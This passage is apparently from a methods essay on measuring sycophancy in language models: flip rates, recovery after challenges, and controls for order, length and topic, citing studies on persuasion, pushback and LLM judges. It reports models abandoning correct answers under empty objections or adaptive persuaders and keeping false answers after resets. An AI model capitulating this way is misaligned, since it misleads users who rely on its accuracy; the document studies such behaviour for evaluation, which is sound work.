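For a language model, the treatment is a challenge, such as a user disputing the answer or a long text supporting the other side. In the simplest test, the evaluator would ask a probe question, challenge the answer, ask the question again, change the subject and ask a third time, all in one conversation. But the model's earlier answers would remain in its context, and by the third time it may have given two that contradict each other.

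Separate copies of the conversation avoid this. The evaluator sends three kinds of request, each many times:

- For the baseline, the probe alone, which is the cold arm.
- For the challenge phase, the challenge turns and then the probe.
- For the recovery phase, the same challenge turns, some recovery turns and then the probe.

Some challenges, such as "Are you sure?", only make sense after the model has answered. The first answer then has to stay in the history, where it can influence the second even without any pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* accounts for this with a matched control. Both versions of the conversation contain the same question, first answer and request to answer again, but only one includes the user's line of pushback. The effect of that line is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

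Withdrawing the challenge is harder in a conversation. Byrne could move the worms to clean water, but an evaluator who deletes the challenge turns only recreates the baseline request. The model will then return to its baseline, apart from chance variation, and the evaluator learns nothing about recovery. A useful recovery phase keeps the challenge in the history and adds later turns, in which the user might stop arguing, change the subject or take the objection back.

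In the diabetes experiment, the return towards baseline during the recovery phase was the main evidence that the vouchers had caused the change. An evaluator of a language model can get that evidence more directly by comparing the challenge with a filler arm of the same length, but still needs the recovery phase to measure how long the influence lasts.

### Flips and recovery

The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the baseline answer after a challenge. The turn of first flip is the challenge at which the model first changes its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced the turn of first flip and the number of flips, using 500 conversations of five turns each. Three models could end with the same flip rate even if one flips at the first challenge, another flips only at the fifth, and a third flips back and forth. A conversation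 in which the model never flips has no turn of first flip, so any average depends on how the evaluator counts those conversations.

The recovery share is the part of the challenge's change that the recovery phase undoes:

recovery share = (challenge − recovery) / (challenge − baseline).

For the teenagers, the recovery share is (5.7 − 3.1) / (5.7 − 1.7) = 65%. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time in the cold arm, 60% after a challenge and 25% after recovery turns. Its recovery share is (60 − 25) / (60 − 10) = 70%. The hysteresis gap is the probability of the wrong answer after recovery minus its probability in the cold arm, which here is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points.

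The recovery share means little when the challenge had hardly any effect. If the frequency of the wrong answer rises from 10% to 12% and then falls to 11%, the recovery share is 50%, but the differences could be due to chance. Reporting the rates for all three phases alongside the share is safer.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) describes a test with a baseline and a challenge but no recovery phase. The researchers asked a model for its view, gave it one of four tasks, then asked again. In the debate task, it argued with another model that took the opposite side. In the persuasion task, the other model spent ten rounds trying to change the first model's view with one technique, such as facts or appeals to empathy. In the other two tasks, which had no persuader, the model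 either read and summarised a long political text, of up to 80,000 words, or researched the text on the web.

Geng and colleagues asked the models for their views and also gave them decisions to make, some of which involved using software tools. GPT-5 mini then judged which view each action implied. The table shows the percentage of views and actions that changed for two of the models.

| | GPT-5, views | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, views | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
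|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 also did all four tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did the reading and research tasks. Grok 4's views changed most after reading, by 27.2%.

Debate appeared to affect GPT-5 about four times as much as reading did, but the two tasks covered different topics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the topic. The debates and persuasion were about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, while the reading and research used 51 political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. The models also disagreed with each other on the safety questions, and a model may hold its view less firmly on such questions.

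The models' actions only partly matched their stated views. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated views, while GPT-5's changed less often. Under persuasion, views shifted mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues suggest that actions also depend on factors such as task demands and safety constraints.

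Some of the mismatch may come from the measure. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and turns away an applicant who has no documents, which the judge counts as support for stricter immigration controls. But the checkpoint's rules require documents, so a model that favours looser controls could also turn the applicant away.

Individual facts in the texts don't seem to explain the effect of reading. In a smaller test, 90% of Grok 4's views changed after it read conservative texts, and the figure was still 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Perhaps the general slant of a text matters more than what it says about the topic. Geng and colleagues asked the final question immediately after each task and left whether the changes last to future work.

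### How often answers change with no challenge

Some of these changes would have happened if the model had simply been asked the same question twice. If a model answers yes with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that answers yes 90% of the time will therefore give different answers in 18% of pairs. Chance produces at most 50% on average, when the model is evenly split on every question. GPT-5's 72.7% after persuasion is well above that limit, and its 54.7% after debate is very unlikely to be chance alone. The 1.7% to 18.4% after reading and research is less clear, because Geng and colleagues do not subtract the changes that asking twice would produce.

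In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models as judges, for example of whether a reply is safe. In three separate checks, they repeated each request ten times, added a meaningless random string to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three checks, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The rates would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

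The floor, meaning the rate at which a model changes its answers without being challenged, also depends on whether the model can see its first answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models asked to answer again without pushback generally kept their first answer more often than an answer from a fresh conversation would have matched it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems. If a test leaves the first answer in the history, its floor should therefore be measured with a control that does the same and asks again without pushback. Repeated answers from fresh conversations could overstate the floor.

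### One challenge or ten

The Meta researchers then challenged the judges' verdicts up to ten times in a row. Four of the six conditions each used one kind of scripted challenge: a request to reconsider, a counter-argument, an expert's opinion or the claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. A fifth condition mixed these four in random order. In the sixth, another model read the conversation so far and wrote each new challenge to fit it. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed after one challenge and after ten. On the five-point scale, a change generally means a move of at least two points.

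| | Two options, after 1 | Two options, after 10 | Five points, after 1 | Five points, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reconsider | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counter-argument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert's opinion | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Three reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

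Repeating a single mild challenge had little effect after the second turn, and the claim about reviewers had no further effect after about the fourth. Only the adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts through all ten turns. In a test with one challenge, the adaptive persuader would have appeared slightly weaker than the claim about reviewers.

The mixture included the claim about reviewers but changed fewer verdicts than that claim did alone. *Jagged Judges* attributes the difference to opening with the strongest claim instead of diluting it with weaker ones. If so, this is an order effect. Perhaps a judge that has already defended its verdict against a mild challenge is more likely to defend it again. But the mixture also used the claim less often, so the test cannot show whether order or repetition caused the difference. A test could separate the two by sending the claim first in one arm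 and fourth in another, with the same challenges around it.

The paper's headline figure for the adaptive persuader is higher, at 62% to 91% depending on the task. It counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it, so it measures whether at least one of three attempts succeeds. The researchers also chose mostly borderline cases. When they repeated the test on one safety task with a random sample, the scripted challenges and their mixture changed 5 to 13 points fewer verdicts, but the persuaders did as well as before.

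Other tests differ in length and in whether the challenges adapt to the model's replies. The debates in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* repeat the same sentence of disagreement in all five rounds, whereas *SPINE* (2026) bases each challenge on the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. As with a live history, adapting the challenges makes the test more realistic but makes models harder to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark usually fixes its number of turns, its wording and whether the user names an answer, so the effect of these choices on the score is unknown.

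### Recovery under a second argument

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, also report recovery, but in a different sense. They asked models to affirm a position, such as a commitment to avoiding harm, and then attacked it with a philosophical argument, for example that nobody has a stable self to hold commitments. In a longer version, they added a second argument from another philosopher and asked whether the model should now revise its position. GPT-4o judged whether the model had moved back towards its original position, stayed where it was or given way further. The table gives these results as percentages and, for comparison, the share of answers that gave way after the first argument.

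| | Gave way after first argument | Recovered | No change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.3 | 11.8 | 56.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.9 | 33.7 | 52.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 47.0 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 55.6 | 50.9 | 43.8 | 5.3 |

Au and Noronha conclude that Nemotron, the most stable model after one argument, recovers worst under continued pressure. It did worsen most often, but a model can only recover if it has given way, and Nemotron rarely had. The last three columns add up to about 100%, so they apparently cover all the conversations. If so, Nemotron recovered in about half of the cases where it had given way (11.8 out of 23.3), and so did Qwen (33.7 out of 68.9).

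The user keeps challenging the model during this test's "recovery" phase, so the phase doesn't show what happens after a challenge ends. The second argument may even help the model recover. In the published example, the user reminds the model that it "initially affirmed the position" and asks whether it should revise that position "entirely", which the model can easily decline to do.

The scoring is also rough. GPT-4o and a human agreed in 78% of cases on whether a model had given way, and two humans agreed in 70%. One difficulty is that a model that keeps its position but adds a qualification can count as having partly given way, even though acknowledging a good point is often the right response.

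### What a flip rate hides

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral scenarios, using nine lines of pushback. Some lines stated an opinion about the right verdict, and others questioned the model's answer without naming an alternative. The table below shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the flip rate for four of the models, compared with the matched control.

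| | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini looks by far the most sycophantic in the first column and close to the least in the second. Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost uncorrelated (average −0.01), so a benchmark that uses only one kind will miss this difference.

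Baseline confidence matters at least as much. The researchers asked every question 21 times with no pushback to see how settled each model's answer was. The stated opinion changed answers about 40 points more often when at least 4 of the 21 answers had differed from the rest than when all 21 were the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 92 points on ten unsettled questions and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. The model's overall figure of 25.5 points describes neither group well, and an evaluator could raise or lower it by choosing different questions.

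A stated opinion can still change a model's answers to questions where its baseline answers were unanimous. Depending on the model, 175 to 223 of the 240 questions had unanimous baselines, so even a small effect on each adds up. For the three models that the stated opinion moved most, these questions contributed about half of the total effect.

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may be returning to its usual one. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 18 of 21 runs, but the evaluator happens to use one of the other three as the baseline. A challenge could then move the model back to "acceptable". When the researchers deliberately started from a model's less common answer, nine of ten models readily switched back under pushback, almost regardless of what the user said. A test that uses only one baseline answer per question would count some of these switches as sycophancy.

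The format of the answer also affects the result. Under pressure, models tended to shift towards the word "no", whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was the action acceptable?" Answering "no" to the first question gives the opposite verdict to answering "no" to the second, so an evaluator who uses only one wording may mistake a bias towards "no" for a change in the model's judgement.

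### Correction and capitulation

A change of answer is justified if the model had made a mistake or the user has given a good reason to reconsider, and is capitulation if the model gives up a sound answer merely because the user objects. Flip rates usually combine the two. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early study of challenges to models' answers, points out that a model trained never to change its answer would get a perfect score on its main measure, though few users would want such a model. *FIGS* (2026) similarly criticises *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* because the user in that test never gives a valid reason to change.

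When a question has a known answer, evaluators can score whether each flip moved toward or away from it. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the changes under the scripted challenges and their mixture moved away from the correct verdict, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. So pressure usually made the judges less accurate, but these figures don't show whether they gave up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. A judge that is right on 80 of 100 cases and changes 30% of its verdicts at random will, on average, spoil 24 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones, so 80% of its changes will be for the worse. Separate flip rates for initially correct and initially wrong verdicts would show whether a judge distinguishes between the two.

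*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* makes this comparison with arithmetic problems, and two models from the same company behaved very differently. After the user stated the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points. It often did the sum again. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, where at least 85% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no working under pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

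Sonnet 4.6 was much less likely to abandon its first answer under pressure when the researchers had given it that answer with a full and correct derivation. A derivation with an error in it also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer it led to, at least when the user only disputed the result, so written working does not guarantee good judgment.

An evaluator can measure both virtues by using two kinds of challenge. One is an empty objection to a correct answer, which the model should resist. The other is a valid correction of a wrong answer, which it should accept. The second rate minus the first shows how well the model distinguishes them, as in this invented example:

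| | Changes after an empty objection | Changes after a valid correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Compliant model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Discerning model | 10% | 80% | 70 |

A flip rate based only on empty objections would rank the stubborn model first, but the difference gives the stubborn and compliant models the same score.

Opinion questions have no answer key, but an evaluator can still vary how good a reason the user gives for disagreeing. If a model has said that an employer may read staff email, one user could reply "I disagree", while another could point out that the employment contract promises not to. Only the second reply gives the model something new to consider. The evaluator should decide in advance which reasons count as good, preferably with several people, because it is easy to find a reason convincing after seeing it change the model's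 answer.

The ideal recovery share also depends on this distinction. After an empty objection, the model should return to its original answer, so the ideal share is 100%. The ideal share after a valid correction is zero, because the original answer was wrong. An average over both kinds of challenge could be 50% both for a model that handles every case correctly and for one that gets every case wrong.

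## Does a model return to its baseline after the challenge ends?

A model often returns only part of the way to its baseline while the challenge stays in its history, though some models return almost completely. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte et al., 2025) found a partial return when a November 2023 version of GPT-4 was given a psychologists' questionnaire for measuring a person's current anxiety.

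The questionnaire has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. With no other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which in a person would count as little or no anxiety. With a 300-word story about a traumatic event in front of each statement, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it averaged 67.8. When a relaxation exercise of the same length followed the story, the average was 44.4. The recovery share is therefore

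(67.8 − 44.4) / (67.8 − 30.8) = 23.4 / 37.0 = 63%.

This average covers very different results. Ben-Zion and colleagues combined five stories with five exercises and ran each combination once. After the story about a natural disaster, an exercise that GPT had written for chatbots brought the score down to 31, almost exactly the baseline. After the story called "military", two exercises about nature scenes lowered the score only from 77.2 to 70, a recovery share of 16%. (The 25 published scores actually average 45.3 and not 44.4, which would make the overall share 61%.)

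Ben-Zion and colleagues sent GPT-4 each of the 20 statements in a separate request, with the texts placed before it. A recovery request contained a story, an exercise and one statement, but no earlier replies from GPT-4 that could have kept its score high. The three scores therefore come from three prepared prompts, not from one conversation in which GPT-4 became anxious and then calmed down. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study listed longer conversations and other models among the open questions.

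As controls, the researchers replaced the traumatic story with a text about two-chamber legislatures, and the relaxation exercise with part of a vacuum cleaner manual. The legislature text produced lower scores than any traumatic story, and the manual lowered scores less than any exercise did, so the length of the texts does not explain the results. But no arm contained a relaxation exercise without a story, so the fall in scores may not be a recovery from the story. The exercises might lower scores from any starting point. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points to a similar experiment in which a mindfulness text more than halved the emotion ratings of models that had read nothing upsetting.

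Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers to the questionnaire and write that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way. Schulz and Scheuber showed the texts to three models from other developers and asked them what a person would score after reading them. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. The scores therefore do not show whether a model is in an anxiety-like state or is continuing a sad or soothing text the way human writing usually continues. Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores rose and fell in all four, but a smaller fall that GPT-4 had shown after the vacuum cleaner manual did not reappear.

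### Taking back a wrong answer

Recovery is easier to interpret when the question has a right answer. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, 500 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer at random before the test. The user first said this "might be" the answer, then was "pretty sure", and finally called it "definitely" correct. The model's reply to each message stayed in the history. In the simplest recovery phase, the user then told the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge only.

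Shnaidman recorded the probability that the model gave to each option letter instead of collecting written answers. The main measure is the hysteresis gap, the rise in the wrong answer's probability that remains after the reset. (In physics, hysteresis is the dependence of a system's state on its past, as when iron stays magnetic after the magnet is removed.) On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 10.5% in the cold arm, 82.6% after the strongest pressure and 35.2% after the reset. Its hysteresis gap is 35.2 − 10.5 = 24.7 percentage points. Its recovery share, the fraction of the rise that the reset reversed, is (82.6 − 35.2) / (82.6 − 10.5) = 66%. The table shows this row with five others.

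| | Cold | After pressure | After reset | Hysteresis gap | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 10.5 | 82.6 | 35.2 | 24.7 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU-Pro | 9.9 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8.4 | 95.7 | 35.6 | 27.2 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 7.6 | 93.3 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 12.6 | 85.2 | 6.8 | −5.8 | 108% |

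The last row has a negative gap because Llama favoured the wrong answer less after the reset than it had in the cold arm. The gap averaged 30.3 points across the 14 pairings of seven models with two tests. Every model had a gap of at least 18 points on MMLU-Pro, but four of the seven had a gap below 4 points on TruthfulQA, so the reset worked fully or almost fully for those four on that test.

The models may have recovered less on MMLU-Pro because they were less accurate on it to begin with. They answered only 27% to 46% of its questions correctly in the cold arm, and a model that is guessing has no stable answer to return to. But they also lost correct answers. After the pressure and the reset, Mistral-7B missed 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly in the cold arm.

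### Nine ways to end a challenge

Shnaidman compared nine recovery operations. The table shows what each leaves in the history and how many of the 14 pairs it restored to baseline.

| Operation | What the model still reads | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset: the user says to ignore the earlier preference | Everything | 2 |
| Retraction: the user admits to having been wrong | Everything | 2 |
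| System reset: the system prompt warns about unsupported claims | Everything | 2 |
| Self-check: the user asks the model to verify the answer internally | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A note that the conversation discussed some options | 11 |
| Reconstruction | The question and a note excluding earlier claims | 12 |
| Deletion | Only the question | 14 |
| Truncation | Only the question and the words of the reset | 14 |
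| Trusted evidence | Everything, plus evidence for the right answer | Not counted |

To count as restored, a pair had to meet five conditions on its averages. The hysteresis gap had to be within 2.5 points of zero, accuracy no more than 1 point below the cold arm, and the probability of the right answer no more than 2.5 points below it. The other two conditions required the model to be about as certain as before.

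These thresholds are strict. After the ordinary reset, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA had undone 96% of the change and Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro only 7%, yet both count as failures. A looser rule that Shnaidman also tried raises the number of passing pairs from 2 to 3 for the reset, the retraction and the system reset, so all three do poorly under either rule. Even the count of 2 seems too high, because one of the two pairs is apparently Llama on TruthfulQA, whose gap of −5.8 points is outside the 2.5-point limit.

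The summary and the reconstruction are much closer to deleting than to talking, because Shnaidman wrote both in advance and neither names the answer the user had argued for. Their few failures therefore cannot come from the wrong answer itself, and probably reflect small effects of the new wording that the strict thresholds pick up. A model summarizing a real conversation might well repeat the false claim, and this test does not show how well such a summary would work.

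Accuracy rose most with the trusted evidence, from 36.8% after the ordinary reset to 92.9%, but Shnaidman built that evidence from the test's own reference answers, so it more or less gave the model the answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy reached 90.3%, about twice the best model's accuracy in the cold arm. This shows that a model can override the earlier pressure when it has good enough information, but it isn't a return to baseline, because a model at its baseline would still make its usual mistakes.

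Removing part of the pressure reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman deleted the user's turns one at a time, starting with the most forceful, and kept the final reset. The average gap fell from 46.2 points with the full history to 40.8 without the strongest turn, and to 27.8 without the two strongest. In the one remaining pressure turn, the user said the answer "might be" the wrong one, which the reset later asked the model to ignore. Deleting that turn too reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

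### What else could cause the gap

The length of the conversation does not explain the loss of accuracy. In Shnaidman's filler arm, which was just as long but had the user give neutral reminders to be factual, the gap was −0.7 points, compared with 30.3 after pressure. Insistence alone does not explain the loss either. When the user argued just as firmly for the right answer, the models gave that answer a probability of 75.5% after the reset and the original wrong answer only 5.3%.

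The wrong answer's appearance in the history explains more of the gap. In three further arms, a single earlier message mentioned the wrong answer without arguing for it, and the model acknowledged the message. The gap was 16.5 points when the message said that some people mention this answer, 7.2 when it called the answer unsupported or incorrect, and 4.6 when it quoted another user's claim and warned against relying on it. One neutral mention therefore produced more than half of the 30.3-point gap seen under pressure. Shnaidman concludes that mere mention is not enough to explain the effect of pressure, and it does not account for the full gap. However, the wrong answer also appeared three times in the pressure arm, which contained several replies from the model, so the rest of the difference may not come from the user's insistence.

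A model might also repeat the letter it had chosen before. To test this, Shnaidman shuffled the letters after the pressure, using the smallest Qwen model. On TruthfulQA, the model chose the old letter 22.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance (22.4%), but chose the same wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time. The carryover is therefore mainly in the content of the answer. Shuffling still reduced it somewhat, from 73% when the letters stayed the same.

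The effect also appeared when the user suggested an implausible wrong answer. For the third of wrong answers least plausible to each model, the average probability was 0.01% in the cold arm and 23% after pressure and reset.

Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's own earlier answers. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, gives some evidence that a user's earlier words can still affect a model when the history contains none of its own answers. In Zhu's test, a user asked for a short program, required it to include empty helper functions, and later withdrew one of those requirements. The history contained only the user's turns, and the model replied only at the end. Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of programs when the user had set two such requirements, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with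 eight. Since the other helper functions were still required, the model may partly have been completing a pattern.

A reminder at the end helped only somewhat. In a separate comparison, one sentence noting the withdrawal lowered the rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length left it at 14.0%. When Zhu rebuilt the request as a fresh list of the requirements still in force, the withdrawn function appeared in none of 378 programs. However, 6.0% of replies to the rebuilt list came in a format that Zhu's software could not read, up from 0.2%. The problem also seems to depend on the model's ability. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included the withdrawn function in about 600 programs each, even without a reminder.

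### What full recovery after deletion can verify

Deletion's score of 14 out of 14 in Shnaidman's comparison follows from the design, because deletion only recreates the baseline request. Shnaidman reads probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so the gap from baseline has to be zero.

Deleting the history is still a useful check on the experiment. If the gap did not close, something other than the visible history would have to be causing it. Schulz and Scheuber use a fresh start to distinguish changes that depend on the text a model is reading from changes that further training has built into its parameters. Only changes to the parameters persist in a new conversation. Some systems also write notes to a memory file and read them at the start of every conversation, so a new conversation gives them a fresh start only if the file is absent. With a commercial model, an incomplete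 return could also mean that stored memory was switched on or that the company updated the model between the two phases.

As a further check, truncation removes the earlier turns but keeps the instruction to reset. In the five pairs with large gaps, the difference from the cold arm was then −0.3 points. The reset instruction therefore did no harm by itself, and the gap after an ordinary reset must come from the earlier turns.

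### Recovery when models write their own answers

Multiple-choice scoring forces a model to spread its probability over the options, so it cannot abstain. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) let models answer factual questions in their own words or abstain. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. The user then pushed a false answer in up to four turns, with a contradiction, a confident assertion, more insistence and an appeal to a trusted reference. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued copies of it in different ways.

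The best-controlled comparison used the same final request after four different histories. The request repeated the question with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". The full history contained the whole argument. The baseline history kept only the original question and the model's correct answer. The neutral history replaced that answer with "I have noted the question." The fresh history was empty. The table shows how many answers were correct.

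| | Full | Baseline | Neutral | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (46 questions) | 16 | 32 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (31 questions) | 27 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (34 questions) | 30 | 34 | 33 | 32 |

With the full history, Llama's accuracy was 57 points lower than with the neutral one (confidence interval 43 to 70). Qwen's was 10 points lower (0 to 23) and DeepSeek's was 9 points lower (from 3 points higher to 21 lower). For Qwen and DeepSeek, the difference amounts to three questions each, and neither difference is significant after Dutta and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. The size of Llama's drop is also uncertain. In an earlier run with the same 46 saved conversations, it gave only 7 correct answers with the full history. The two runs differed in technical details such as random seeds and request format, and Dutta and colleagues do not identify which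 mattered.

Of Llama's 30 failures with the full history, 17 gave the false answer, and in the other 13 it abstained or answered something else. Llama never gave the false answer with an empty history, so a hysteresis gap calculated from these counts would be 37 points. Its loss of correct answers was larger, at 54 points. The hysteresis gap can therefore understate the loss of correct answers when a model is free to abstain.

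Llama also did worse with its own correct answer in the history (32) than with no history (41), though this difference is not significant after correction either. If the difference is real, the final request may be responsible, because it told the model to disregard earlier claims and the only earlier claim was the model's correct answer. A verbal reset could then hurt performance when the earlier answer was correct.

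### The same flip rate with opposite recoveries

A recovery phase can reveal differences that a flip rate misses. In the main part of their study, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions it had known, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so on 92.5%. The user then asked each model to set the user's claims aside and answer again. DeepSeek returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, and Llama in 24 of 300. The comparison is inexact because the two models had known different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a 92-point difference.

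Larger models mostly recovered with the conversation history in place. Dutta and colleagues tested six models through commercial services, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. These models adopted the false answer 87 times, then answered correctly in 79 of those cases with the full history and 75 with it deleted, so deletion brought no overall benefit. The final request was worded differently in the two conditions, and some models contributed only six cases. Still, these results and those from Zhu's stronger models suggest that poor recovery is mainly a problem in small models. All seven of Shnaidman's models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies tested recovery from false claims in the leading commercial models of 2026.

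Changing the subject helped Llama recover in one set of cases but had little effect in another. In the first set of 47 cases, the user disagreed mildly, only suggesting the false answer. Llama then gave 24 correct answers when asked again immediately, 33 after five unrelated exchanges, and 39 after a fresh start. In the second set of 70 cases, which used other wordings of the pressure, it gave 1 correct answer when asked again immediately, 4 after the same five exchanges, and 38 after a fresh start.

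Evidence also helped much less than in Shnaidman's test. Dutta and colleagues took 115 cases in which three models had adopted a false answer, then had the user make another false claim alongside a verified passage that contradicted it. The models gave the right answer in only 24 cases, compared with 108 when the user stated the right answer without evidence. These models seem to have followed the user's latest claim more than the evidence, so a user who retracts a mistake may do better to state the right answer than to ask the model to ignore the wrong one.

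### Losing valid corrections

Deletion removes the influence of false claims, so a developer might want to automate it. Dutta and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever a model changed its answer, their system asked it the question again in two fresh conversations, with a different wording in each. If the two new answers agreed, the system returned that answer; otherwise, it abstained.

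The system reduced the cases in which a model persisted in a false answer from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate set of 200 conversations, where the user correctly challenged a model's wrong answer, the models accepted 163 corrections without the system and none with it. The fresh conversations left out the user's valid corrections along with the misleading claims, so each model had only its original, incorrect knowledge to rely on.

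## How can an evaluator tell an order effect from length, topic or chance?

An evaluator can tell an order effect from length, topic or chance by putting the same probe after several conversation histories, chosen so that each comparison rules out at least one of the other explanations.

### Which arms to run

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model becomes more willing to let employers read staff email after two earlier questions, one about recording meetings and one about office cameras. The probe, the system prompt and the model's settings must be identical in every arm. Five arms cover the main explanations:

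- In the cold arm, the model receives only the email question.
- In the related-history arm, the questions about recordings and cameras come first, each with a reply.
- In the filler arm, two exchanges of the same length about pasta and tides come first.
- In the same-topic arm, two neutral exchanges about office email come first, such as how an archive works.
- In the reversed arm, the questions about recordings and cameras swap places, and the email question still comes last.

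| Comparison | What the two arms have in common | What cannot explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Related history and filler | Length and number of turns | Length |
| Related history and same topic | Length and topic | Length or topic |
| Related history and reversed | All the same turns | Length, topic or the presence of any particular turn |
| Cold and a second cold run | Everything | Anything but chance |

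The reversed arm works best with a fixed history, because swapping the questions in a live history also changes the model's replies to them, so the two arms no longer contain the same turns.

Suppose the model says yes 30% of the time in the cold arm, 22% after filler and 45% after the related history. The effect relative to the cold arm is 45 − 30 = 15 points, which is the difference between users who have had this conversation and users who open with the email question. The effect relative to filler is 45 − 22 = 23 points, which is what the content of the two questions adds to a conversation of that length. The figures differ because the unrelated filler conversation itself lowers the rate by 8 points.

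Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who presents the 23 points as the change from asking directly overstates that change by about half. In Jordan's study of refused requests, using the harmless-question arm as the reference instead of the cold arm would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models. If the reversed arm gave 44%, the presence of the two earlier questions would matter, but their order would hardly matter.

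The filler needs some care, because harmless turns can have effects of their own. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, used language models as graders that answered yes or no to questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for release. Fifty earlier turns with a balanced mix of verdicts on other code shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers by 30 percentage points compared with the cold arm. Fifty factual exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, shifted them by only 5. For Llama 3.2 3B the shifts were 45 and 18 points. An evaluator who used the balanced verdicts as filler would have mistaken much of the effect of grading for an effect of length. (The factual exchanges were probably much shorter than those about code, so the two histories matched in number of turns but not in length.)

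### Separating carryover from the other influences

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = average + item + position + condition + carryover + chance.

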